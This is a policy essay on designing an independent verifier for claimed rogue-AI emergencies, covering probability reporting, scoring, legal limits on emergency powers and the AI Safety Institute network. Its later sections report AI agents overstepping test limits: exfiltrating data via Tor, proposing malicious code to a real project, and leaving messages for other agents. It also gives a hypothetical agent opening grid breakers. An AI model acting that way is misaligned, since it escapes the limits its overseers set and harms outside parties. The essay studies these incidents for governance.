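The verifier could publish three reports on a fixed schedule. For each proposition, the reports would give the finding, its probability, the verifier's confidence, what would change the finding, and who supplied the evidence. The first report would mostly establish what is known, and the second would inform the government's decision. The schedule would allow about as much time for the third as passed between METR's agreement with OpenAI and the published report.

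The next table shows the billing example's entries for one proposition, that no person directed the agents. All the figures are invented. In this version, investigators eventually discover that an angry engineer gave the order.

| | 24 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The AI company denies that anyone ordered the deletion; investigators have read no transcripts | No order in the third of the transcripts that investigators have searched; the model sometimes deletes accounts unprompted in reruns | An engineer ordered the deletion |
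| Probability that no person directed the agents | 50% | 75% | 2% |
| Confidence | Low | Low | High |
| What would change it | An order in the transcripts | An order in the unread transcripts or the test system's login records | Evidence that somebody forged the order |
| Who supplied the evidence | The AI company | The AI company; the investigators' own reruns | Login records that investigators copied themselves; interviews with staff |

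The 72-hour report had given low confidence and named the records that could overturn its finding, so the fall from 75% to 2% is less embarrassing than it looks. ODNI requires analysts to explain how new information changed their judgments. A verifier should go further and print the old figures beside the new ones, so readers don't have to search for the revision.

The last entry shows readers that, after 24 hours, the finding depends entirely on the company's word, so they can discount it.

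Here are the probabilities for all six propositions in the same story, with the verifier's confidence in brackets.

| Proposition | 24 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 98% (high) | 99% (high) | 99% (high) |
| An AI system took part | 85% (moderate) | 97% (high) | 99% (high) |
| It was this model | 70% (low) | 95% (high) | 99% (high) |
| No person directed it | 50% (low) | 75% (low) | 2% (high) |
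| The danger continues | 40% (low) | 10% (moderate) | 2% (high) |
| Ordinary powers cannot contain it | 15% (moderate) | 3% (high) | 1% (high) |

The full claim cannot be more probable than its least probable part, so the probability on Thursday that all six propositions are true is at most 3%, even though the verifier is nearly certain about the first three. The report should state this limit at the top, because a minister who wants to close data centers will be tempted to quote the 99%.

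### What air crash investigators publish

The NTSB is more cautious. Its investigators brief reporters at the crash site but release only facts, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). The board's members usually vote on the probable cause 12 to 18 months after the accident.

In between, the board publishes a preliminary report that does not state a cause. For example, after a Mexican Navy plane crashed into Galveston Bay, Texas, shortly before Christmas 2025, the board released a four-page report on January 30. An aviation expert said it did not give an exact cause (Natario, 2026, *NTSB releases preliminary report into the deadly Galveston plane crash*).

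A preliminary report can still rule out some explanations. After a police helicopter crashed in Virginia in 2017, the NTSB reported no evidence that another aircraft, an animal or an object had struck it, according to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report On Police Helicopter Crash*. A verifier should likewise look early for explanations it can rule out, as the aviation regulator did when it cleared its AI system on the evening of the November 2026 flight stoppage.

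A factual report can also leave out too much. The Air Current criticized the board's preliminary report on a United Airlines Boeing 777 that had lost altitude after takeoff. The report gave the location, destination, aircraft type and registration but omitted the loss of altitude, so readers could not tell what the board was investigating.

The NTSB can postpone its judgment about the cause because nobody usually needs that judgment to decide whether to use emergency powers. If a verifier published only facts, ministers would have to estimate the probabilities themselves, with less expertise and perhaps a stake in the answer. The verifier should separate facts from analysis, as the NTSB does, but publish both during the emergency, first what investigators have observed and then what they think it means.

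Airlines and manufacturers that help with an NTSB investigation may not release information from it without approval, and under the board's guidance, manufacturers should not insist that their equipment played no harmful part. An AI developer could accept similar limits in return for a role in the verifier's investigation. But these limits would not bind a president or minister who made the claim, so the verifier would still need to publish early.

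### Scoring past findings

Officials have more reason to trust a verifier's 80% estimate if about 80% of the claims it rated that way in the past turned out to be true. They can also judge its record with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

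A verifier graded by the Brier score, where lower is better, can expect its best score when it reports the probability it actually believes. If it believes that a claim has probability p but reports q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. For example, a verifier that believes a claim is 80% likely to be true can expect a score of 0.16 if it reports 80%, 0.20 if it exaggerates to 100%, and 0.25 if it hedges to 50%.

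Weather forecasters can collect hundreds of results a year, but a verifier might need several years to collect ten. Suppose it assesses ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are false is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a verifier that dismissed every claim without looking would then have a perfect Brier score of 0. In the long run its score would average 0.10, where lower is better. That is much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, yet the verifier would miss every real emergency. A fairer comparison is with always answering 10%, which averages 0.09 in the long run.

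Scoring each proposition separately at 24 and 72 hours would turn ten claims into 120 forecasts. But forecasts about the same incident tend to be right or wrong together, so these would provide much less information than 120 unrelated ones. Drills would help more. Outsiders could stage incidents on a test network, withhold the true explanation, and score the verifier's reports afterwards. Drills would expose serious overconfidence before a real emergency did, though a good record in them would not prove that the verifier could handle a hostile developer.

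An outside scorer also has to decide which past claims were true, or the verifier would be grading its own work. Some claims will never have a clear answer because the records are gone, and the scorer should publish a list of those too.

### Selective quotation and the case for silence

One objection to publishing hedged findings is that people will ignore the hedges or quote only what suits them. This happened in October 2002, when the US government published a version of its intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the qualifications in the classified original, as a Senate committee later complained. Congress authorized the war that month. Even the original used confidence levels without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University.

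News coverage can omit qualifications without bad intent. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* says that agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but leaves out that every case the investigators found was a small test. The article does warn that the account may be incomplete.

To make its qualifications harder to remove, the verifier should state its uncertainty as a number within the finding, release the report to officials and the public at the same time, and correct misquotations the same day. A determined government could still misuse the report, but anyone could compare its version with the original. Giving a number also seems to reduce trust very little. In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while vague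 verbal hedges reduced it more. They tested figures such as unemployment, and people may react differently during an emergency.

A second objection is that silence is safer, because an early mistake could cause panic or ruin the verifier's reputation. In the billing example, a minister could have quoted the 75% on Thursday and falsely told the country that the agents had acted alone. But the minister could have said the same if the verifier had stayed silent, and the public would not have known that the full claim had at most a 3% chance of being true. ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", which seems the right rule for a verifier too.

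It makes sense for investigators to withhold some details, such as the name of a suspect they have not yet interviewed, but less sense to withhold the state of the evidence. If they have seen only what the claimant gave them, they can say so in one sentence of their first report, and ministers will know that nobody independent has confirmed the claim.

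## How a finding could constrain emergency powers

American law does not require a president to wait for a technical finding before declaring an emergency, or to read one afterwards. A verifier could therefore report on time that a claim is probably false without changing what the government does. If legislators want findings to constrain emergency powers, they have to give them legal effect in the statutes that grant those powers.

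### Four legal links

A statute can link a finding to an emergency power in four ways. It can treat the finding as advice, which officials may ignore. It can forbid officials to use the power until they have a supporting finding. It can let the power begin at once but lapse after a fixed time unless a finding supports it. Or it can leave the decision to a court or legislature that must consider the finding.

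| Legal link | Verifier is late | Verifier's members disagree | Verifier is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Officials act on the claimant's account | Officials quote the side that suits them | Officials do what they already intended |
| Finding required first | No power, even if the attack is real | Depends on the statute's voting rule | No power |
| Power lapses without a finding | The power runs to the deadline, then ends | Depends on the statute's voting rule | The power ends at the deadline |
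| Court or legislature must consider it | It postpones the decision or relies on other evidence | It hears both sides | The side with the burden of proof loses |

In July 2022, nine of the World Health Organization's advisers on mpox opposed declaring an international emergency and six supported it, but the director-general declared one anyway. Non-binding advice was probably a sufficient safeguard there, because such a declaration doesn't let anyone close a network or detain people. But advice is a weak safeguard when the official who receives it also wants emergency powers.

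Requiring a finding before an emergency order gives the best protection against a false claim, but a real attack could continue for days while investigators read transcripts. It also rewards a developer for stalling, since there can be no order without a report.

A power that lapses by default puts the burden on the officials who want to keep it, so they have a reason to help the verifier finish. American emergencies now put the burden on those who want to end them. The United States had 51 active national emergencies on November 5, the oldest of them 47 years old, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Congress once had a way to end them that a president could not veto, but the Supreme Court rejected such procedures in 1983. A lapse rule would also need to stop officials from redeclaring the same emergency the next day on the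 same facts. A developer could still gain by stalling the verifier, so a judge might grant one short extension if the developer caused the delay.

Courts can enforce limits on emergency powers, but often slowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs, more than ten months after the president announced the broadest tariffs under the act. The ruling concerned what the statute permits, so a finding about the facts would not have changed it. A finding could matter more under a rule proposed on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. Under that rule, courts would presume that a broad emergency statute adds no new power where a specific statute already covers the action. To apply that presumption, a judge would want to know whether ordinary powers can contain the danger, which is the last of the six propositions.

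Disagreement and indecision among investigators do less damage if the verifier reports probabilities and the statute sets a threshold for using each emergency power. If one investigator thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true and another thinks it is 60% likely, both estimates still meet a 5% threshold. The statute could apply the threshold to the median of the investigators' estimates.

### How likely the claim must be

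The earlier rule for weighing a false alarm against a missed emergency can set a separate threshold for each power. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, H the harm of granting a power needlessly, and L the loss from withholding it in a real emergency. Granting the power has an expected loss of (1 − p)H and withholding it has an expected loss of pL, so granting is better when p exceeds H/(H + L). The table sets L at 20 in arbitrary units.

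| Power | H | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: isolate one data center | 1 | 5% |
| Broad: take control of every large data center | 10 | 33% |
| Sweeping: control communications nationwide | 40 | 67% |

For each power, p should be the probability of the facts that would make that power necessary. A 90% probability that an AI system caused a blackout does not mean a 90% probability that the government needs to control the telephone network.

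The rule also helps decide which legal link suits each power. If about 10% of claims are true, as in the earlier illustration, an unchecked claim passes the 5% threshold for the narrow power, so that power can begin at once and lapse later. The claim falls well short of the 33% threshold for the broad power, so that power should wait for a finding. A sweeping power should also require a vote by a legislature.

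Officials should compare each power with the next narrower one, because comparing it with doing nothing makes it look too attractive. Suppose isolating one data center would prevent 18 of the 20 units of loss. Controlling communications would then prevent only two more, but would cause an additional 39 units of loss if the claim is false. The extra step is therefore justified only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 39/41, or about 95%.

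Suspending an election is harder still to justify. Voters would lose their means of removing the government that made the mistake, and suspending the vote would not disconnect any computers. If H is 200 and L is 1, the threshold is 99.5%. A verifier could hardly ever be that sure within three days, so evidence strong enough to justify isolating a data center overnight would fall far short of what is needed to suspend an election.

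### Who chooses H and L

The rule's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers, and whoever wants the power benefits from a large L. With H at 40, raising L from 20 to 200 lowers the threshold from 67% to 17%, and raising it to 2,000 lowers the threshold to 2%. An official who says that humanity's survival is at stake can set L so high that almost any rumor meets the threshold, and an opponent can block any use of the power by inflating H.

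Even honest officials may misjudge H. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. For nearly three weeks, the order affected many more people than it covered.

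A legislature could make manipulation harder by setting a threshold for each power before anyone knows who will make the next claim. The verifier would then estimate only p. The law already requires different amounts of proof for different intrusions, such as probable cause for a search and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has proposed requiring a warrant based on probable cause before the government freezes an American's assets under IEEPA. But the Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be reduced to a percentage, and legislators may be just as reluctant to put a percentage in a statute. They could instead rank the powers and require stronger proof for each step up, which would preserve much of the benefit.

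### The argument over AI and emergency powers

Fear of AI could lead officials to use emergency powers when nothing has happened yet. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that concern about catastrophic risks could make this normal for both state and federal officials. Sanders's speech, which called AI a national emergency without citing an event, gives the warning some support. Requiring a verifier's finding before officials use these powers would address much of Frazier's concern, because a verifier can confirm a specific event but not a general sense of danger. The requirement would also leave a government without emergency powers against a danger that has not yet produced an event, but a legislature usually has time to address such dangers with an ordinary law.

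The law professor Ilya Somin objects to how presidents use emergency powers in general. In 2025 he accused the Trump administration of "invoking spurious emergencies" over immigration and trade (*My New Lawfare Article "Trump's 'Emergencies' Are Pretexts for Undermining the Constitution"*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) sets out reforms he developed with another law professor, Joshua Braver. EconoTimes reports that emergency declarations would lapse after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless Congress passed a new law. The Brennan Center prefers 30 days. Somin would also limit actions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and would let courts examine whether the threat is real.

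This timetable would suit a verifier well, because Congress would have the 72-hour report and perhaps another week of evidence before it voted. But two weeks is a long time for the government to control every large data center on the basis of an unchecked claim, so the broadest powers need either a shorter limit or a finding before they take effect.

Other people worry more that the government will act too late. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) argued in August for the AI Kill Switch Act, noting that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to draft safety rules that include a kill switch, two years after he vetoed a bill that contained the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In December, he was planning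 an order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

In Perez's study, two language models classified 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have stopped an agent but did not, technical capacity was mostly what was missing. This gives some support for requiring a working switch, but less for new emergency powers, because legal authority was less often missing. The law also has to specify when officials may use the switch. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes recent proposals in California and Congress for leaving this out and assuming that somebody will recognize an imminent catastrophe.

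### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the June export-control order on Anthropic's models came out of what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic executives. Anthropic accepted at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process "grounded in technical facts".

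Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court first (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A court order could last 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The FRONTIER Act would allow a 45-day suspension without a prior court order.

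Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. A verifier's finding would probably be one piece of evidence among several. The judge would also have to consider the harm (H) that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm (L) of leaving the model running. The objection is a little too strong, because the government must already show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage before the court can act. But a judge could not tell from the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" whether a 5% risk is enough.

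Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws.

The draft would protect well against an invented emergency, because an official would have to prove the danger to a judge. But nobody in government could suspend the model until the judge ruled, so it would protect poorly against a fast attack. Letting officials isolate a model for 72 hours while the court considered the verifier's first findings would fix much of that problem, with modest drawbacks.

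### A claimed attack on the power grid

Suppose breakers open at 14 substations one morning and two million people lose power. An hour later the energy secretary announces that a rogue AI in a named data center is attacking the grid. The secretary asks for the narrow, broad and sweeping powers in the threshold table.

In this country, the narrow power takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the verifier's estimate exceeds 5%. The broad power requires a finding above 33%, and the sweeping power requires a finding above 67% and a vote of the legislature. The last three columns give the verifier's estimated probability that each power is needed. All the figures are invented.

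| Hour | What happens | Narrow | Broad | Sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary makes the claim. Engineers cut the data center's outside connections but leave its machines on to preserve their memory. The verifier orders everyone to keep their records. | 10% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 6 | The grid operator's logs show that remote commands opened the breakers, so a storm did not cause the blackout. | 15% | 3% | Under 1% |
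| 12 | The commands came through a maintenance contractor's account. The intruder adapted to error messages, as an agent would. | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 24 | The verifier publishes its first report. | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 30 | Another city loses power. The secretary calls it a second attack and demands control of every large data center. | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| 34 | Engineers trace the second blackout to a power line that overloaded after the first. | 25% | 5% | 1% |
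| 42 | A cloud firm's records match the commands to machines in the named data center. | 70% | 8% | 1% |
| 48 | A judge rejects the developer's objection to handing over transcripts. | 70% | 8% | 1% |
| 58 | The transcripts show that the contractor told an agent to practice restarting a simulated grid. Somebody had given it passwords to the real one by mistake. | 40% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 66 | Investigators stop the agent and cancel its passwords, but cannot account for two machines it used. | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |
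| 72 | The verifier publishes its second report. The two machines stay isolated and the rest of the data center reconnects. | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |

As the secretary said, an AI system caused the first blackout without anyone telling it to, which made the blackout a rogue-AI event by the usual definition. That did not justify taking over other data centers, because the danger was confined to one agent that engineers had already cut off.

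The 12% is the median of the investigators' five final estimates, which ranged from 4% to 20%. The member with the lowest estimate thought the danger was too small to justify keeping even two machines isolated. The median rule allowed the panel to reach a finding without claiming to be unanimous.

If the verifier's findings had been only advice, the secretary could have taken over every data center at hour 30 because of an overloaded power line. If every power had required a finding first, the agent would have stayed connected for at least the first day. Under Anthropic's draft, the agent would have stayed connected until a judge ruled.

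Withholding its transcripts until hour 80 would not have helped the developer. The cloud firm's records would still have supported an estimate of about 70% at hour 72, and the whole data center would have stayed isolated. The choice of H also matters. If the data center ran a hospital's patient records, cutting it off would do far more than one unit of harm, and the order should let the hospital's traffic through.

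### Leaders who ignore the finding

A statute alone cannot stop a leader determined to seize power from ignoring the verifier or taking control of it first. But such a leader needs other people to cooperate, and a public finding can give them a reason to refuse.

Legislators can sometimes act faster than any verifier. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament and the election commission. He later said the commission's computers were vulnerable to hacking. Within three hours, 190 legislators had voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. No investigator could have checked the computers in that time, but a verifier could have announced within an hour that nobody had shown it evidence of an attack. A full finding would have been ready long before the Constitutional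 Court removed Yoon four months later.

Some of the Korean soldiers moved slowly or held back that night. American soldiers must obey lawful orders. A report that an attack has ended would not by itself make an order unlawful, but it could give an officer grounds to consult a lawyer before seizing a data center. No one knows how many officers would do so.

Judges cannot inspect a data center, so they need somebody other than the claimant to describe what happened there. Whether they will use that evidence depends partly on how much they defer to the president. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes the two professors' case for "strong, nondeferential judicial review". Braver's *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* (2026) adds that courts must examine the history of the Insurrection Act, which allows domestic use of troops, before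 deciding whether to defer over it. Presidents have obeyed rulings against their use of emergency powers, as President Truman did in 1952 when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War and he gave them back.

A government may ask its allies to share intelligence, cut network links or join a counterattack, and the allies can read the finding before they agree. In March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, but the council never authorized the invasion, and France and Germany, which refused to take part, could cite the inspectors' reports.

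## Whether the AI Safety Institute network could do the job

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest existing body to an international verifier. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, already employ people to test advanced AI models, and those people meet regularly to compare methods. If the network could check a claimed emergency, governments would not have to build a new body from scratch.

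### What the network does

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), announced the network's new name and Britain's appointment as coordinator. It presented the change as a stronger focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI.

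Members have run joint tests from the start. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model and found that small differences in method could change the results. By July 2025 members were testing agents for hacking ability and for leaks of sensitive information. Both exercises were mainly meant to improve the tests, not to judge the models. This experience would help a verifier, because two teams that rerun the same transcript and get different answers need to know whether their own settings caused the difference.

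UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check transcripts for errors, and state their uncertainty. They had not settled two questions that an incident investigation would face from the start: how much sensitive information evaluators should share, and how to test a whole system, such as a model with its tools, rather than the model alone.

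The network's first best-practice document followed in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping logs. The French institute published a companion piece for evaluators who are short of time. It recommends first working out which decision the results will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests. This advice would suit a verifier with three days well, although the piece is about evaluations in general.

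None of these texts gives the network a role in investigating incidents. When governments agreed in May 2024 to create the network, Britain said the institutes would also monitor AI harms and safety incidents, but that aim does not appear in the announcements of December 2025, February 2026 or July 2026.

Recent diplomacy has not filled the gap. On November 9, 2026, nine countries and a group of AI companies signed a declaration in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) mentions the network only as a way to make evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible. On incident alerts, which it treats separately, the signatories promise to build on existing arrangements and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they name nobody to run one. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. *AI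 firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the US treasury secretary took part in the talks but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and "enable verification" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They wanted the institution to build on existing mechanisms, which could include the network, though they did not name the network.

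### The British, American and European members

A verifier needs legal powers, skilled staff, access to models and some independence from the politicians who would use the emergency powers. The three network members best placed to supply these have different strengths.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI (United States) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand evidence | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | None; relies on agreements with developers | Yes, backed by fines, for models on the EU market |
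| Technical staff | Experienced in rerunning models after an incident | Skilled but very few | Its own staff, plus independent experts it can appoint |
| Access to models | Often before release, but interrupted in September 2026 | Before release, from the largest American developers | A legal right, which an American export order could obstruct |
| Distance from government | Part of the science ministry | Part of the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Part of the European Commission; separate from national governments |

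The American center, previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), depends on voluntary agreements that began with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Perez records that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, and that the president's June order on AI and cybersecurity expressly declined to authorize mandatory approval of new models. The government still has influence without such a law. OpenAI, for example, delayed releasing GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, though under protest. But a company accused of causing an emergency could stop cooperating.

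The center might also be unable to publish what it found. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the center would probably keep testing models, but that it was unclear whether it could share its findings with the public. Its stated role in the network is also a problem. NIST, which houses the center, promises in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Delegates to standards meetings normally do this, but an investigator judging a claim against an American company should not.

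The EU AI Office has the best legal position. It is also more independent, because national governments hold most emergency powers in Europe. If a French minister claimed that a rogue AI had attacked the railways, the AI Office would not work for the minister. It would be less neutral if the proposed remedy was to take a model off the European market, since the Commission, which the office is part of, can require that itself.

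European law may not be enough to obtain evidence held in the United States. Washington's June export-control order on Anthropic's models also applied to foreign governments, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*. A developer that received a European demand for access during such an order could not comply with both. The June order did not create this conflict because it came seven weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

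China is outside the network, as is its counterpart to the member institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Members have no established way to get transcripts or staff accounts from a Chinese developer, so it would be hard to confirm or disprove a claim against one. Beijing would also have grounds to distrust the network's findings, because NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the purposes of American participation.

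### When the coordinator had an incident

About three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, UK AISI, the network's coordinator, had to investigate itself. It had been comparing two practice networks for hackers by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The institute's own account lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, which came from 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

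On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They declared an incident, stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI, by comparison, had let its hacking test continue after staff found agents using a server as a message board.

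The hour is counted from discovery, however, and the agents had begun acting out of bounds on July 25. Nobody was watching the runs live. General monitoring raised the alert when an agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the software project. An agent that used ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. Before the alert, one agent had left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

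The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It also found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without doing something it wasn't allowed to do. The institute did not use this as an excuse, because agents had also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. It told GitHub before publishing and contacted other people the agents had targeted. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

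This is a good record for an organization investigating itself, and it suggests that the institute's staff could work at the speed an emergency requires. But the institute itself decided which of its agents' actions were out of bounds, searched the transcripts and judged the harm. A less honest organization could have reported four actions instead of 19 without outsiders noticing.

The institute was still discussing the scope of METR's independent review when it published its account. Nine other members of the network had some experience of testing agents and the standing of a government body, which METR lacks, but the account does not mention asking any of them. METR was probably the practical choice because there was no agreed procedure for making such a request to another member.

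### Seventeen days without new models

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it came first "because they're American companies".

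The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days between the two newspaper reports are only a rough measure of the interruption. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute before Politico's story, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two such refusals within a month. The reversal freed developers to share models again, but they may not have done so immediately.

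The American reason had some merit. A model that is unusually good at finding security flaws could endanger government systems if it spread before anyone had repaired those flaws. The request also covered new models before their release, and the institute still completed its study of Mythos 5, which it published in October.

But unreleased models can cause incidents too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If an unreleased model had broken into a British hospital in late September, the institute would have needed the kind of access that the White House had just asked developers to refuse. Five consecutive 72-hour deadlines could have passed before the policy changed.

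The episode was part of a wider tightening of control in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials decided in August to show the government's new framework for evaluating models only to participating companies, which left American allies outside the process to guess at its contents. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that developers needed government approval for their lists of partners with access to the most capable hacking models. A White House official denied giving such approvals and said companies took part voluntarily.

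In the September dispute, the United States, which founded the network, obstructed Britain, which coordinates it. None of the network's published texts obliges one member to let another test a model, so Britain had no agreement to invoke. It had to rely on diplomacy, which worked, but too slowly to be useful in an emergency. Most other members would be in a weaker position, because they depend on the same few American developers and have less influence in Washington.

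### The case for starting with the network

Even so, a new body would take years to acquire what the network's members already have. Developers trust UK AISI enough to switch off their safety filters for its tests, and its staff have built simulated environments for rerunning an attack. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) draws on past crises to argue that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

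Involving several states would also make findings more credible. The public might dismiss a British finding about a British emergency as politics, but it would be harder to dismiss one that investigators from Kenya, South Korea and Canada had reached separately. Investigations could also move faster because the members are in different time zones. Teams in Seoul, London and Ottawa could pass a case from one to the next and, with slightly adjusted office hours, work on it around the clock without anybody working at night.

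The main objection is that a government asking the network for help would have no right to an answer. Any developer can refuse to cooperate with the British and American institutes, and every institute works for a government that might be making the claim itself or might not want to offend an ally. The network could be very useful when everyone involved wants the facts, as Britain did in July, but it would be weakest when a powerful member or a developer did not want them established.

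### A plan for sharing incidents across borders

In May 2026, The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published a report calling for incident-management infrastructure spread across many countries, which would deal with part of this. According to its *Research and insights*, governments, international organizations and leading developers would use the system to detect, prepare for and jointly respond to incidents. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the group's argument that damage from general-purpose AI crosses borders and that existing ways of sharing information are inadequate.

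The group particularly wants common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response, according to The Future Society's *International AI governance*. In October it added that governments need to be able to detect and handle incidents at home as well as warn each other. The design would fit the network well because each country would keep its own responders. In the billing example, suppose electricity suppliers in Canada and Japan had also lost customer accounts that night. If all three countries recorded the model version and the times in the same format, their institutes might see the connection within hours.

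An early-warning system can also spread a false claim. Suppose American officials send out an alert that rogue agents have attacked the electricity supplier, and the other nine members pass it to their ministers. Ten governments would then be repeating a claim that depends on one company's server logs. Every alert should therefore name whoever supplied the evidence, as the verifier's own reports would, but someone would still have to check the claim separately.

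Funding is likely to be a problem for any plan of this kind. Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that institutions underinvest in responding to AI failures because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on a few. He recommends that institutions tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular events, including how they would decide what to do. Britain might promise, for instance, to send four investigators within six hours of a request from another member. Other members could then plan around that promise, and would notice if Britain broke it.

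### Four changes

The network first needs a written mandate from its members that allows it to investigate claimed emergencies and requires it to answer requests from a member government, a victim or a legislature that has to vote on emergency powers. Members would also need criteria for accepting cases, because investigating every suspicious outage would exhaust the staff.

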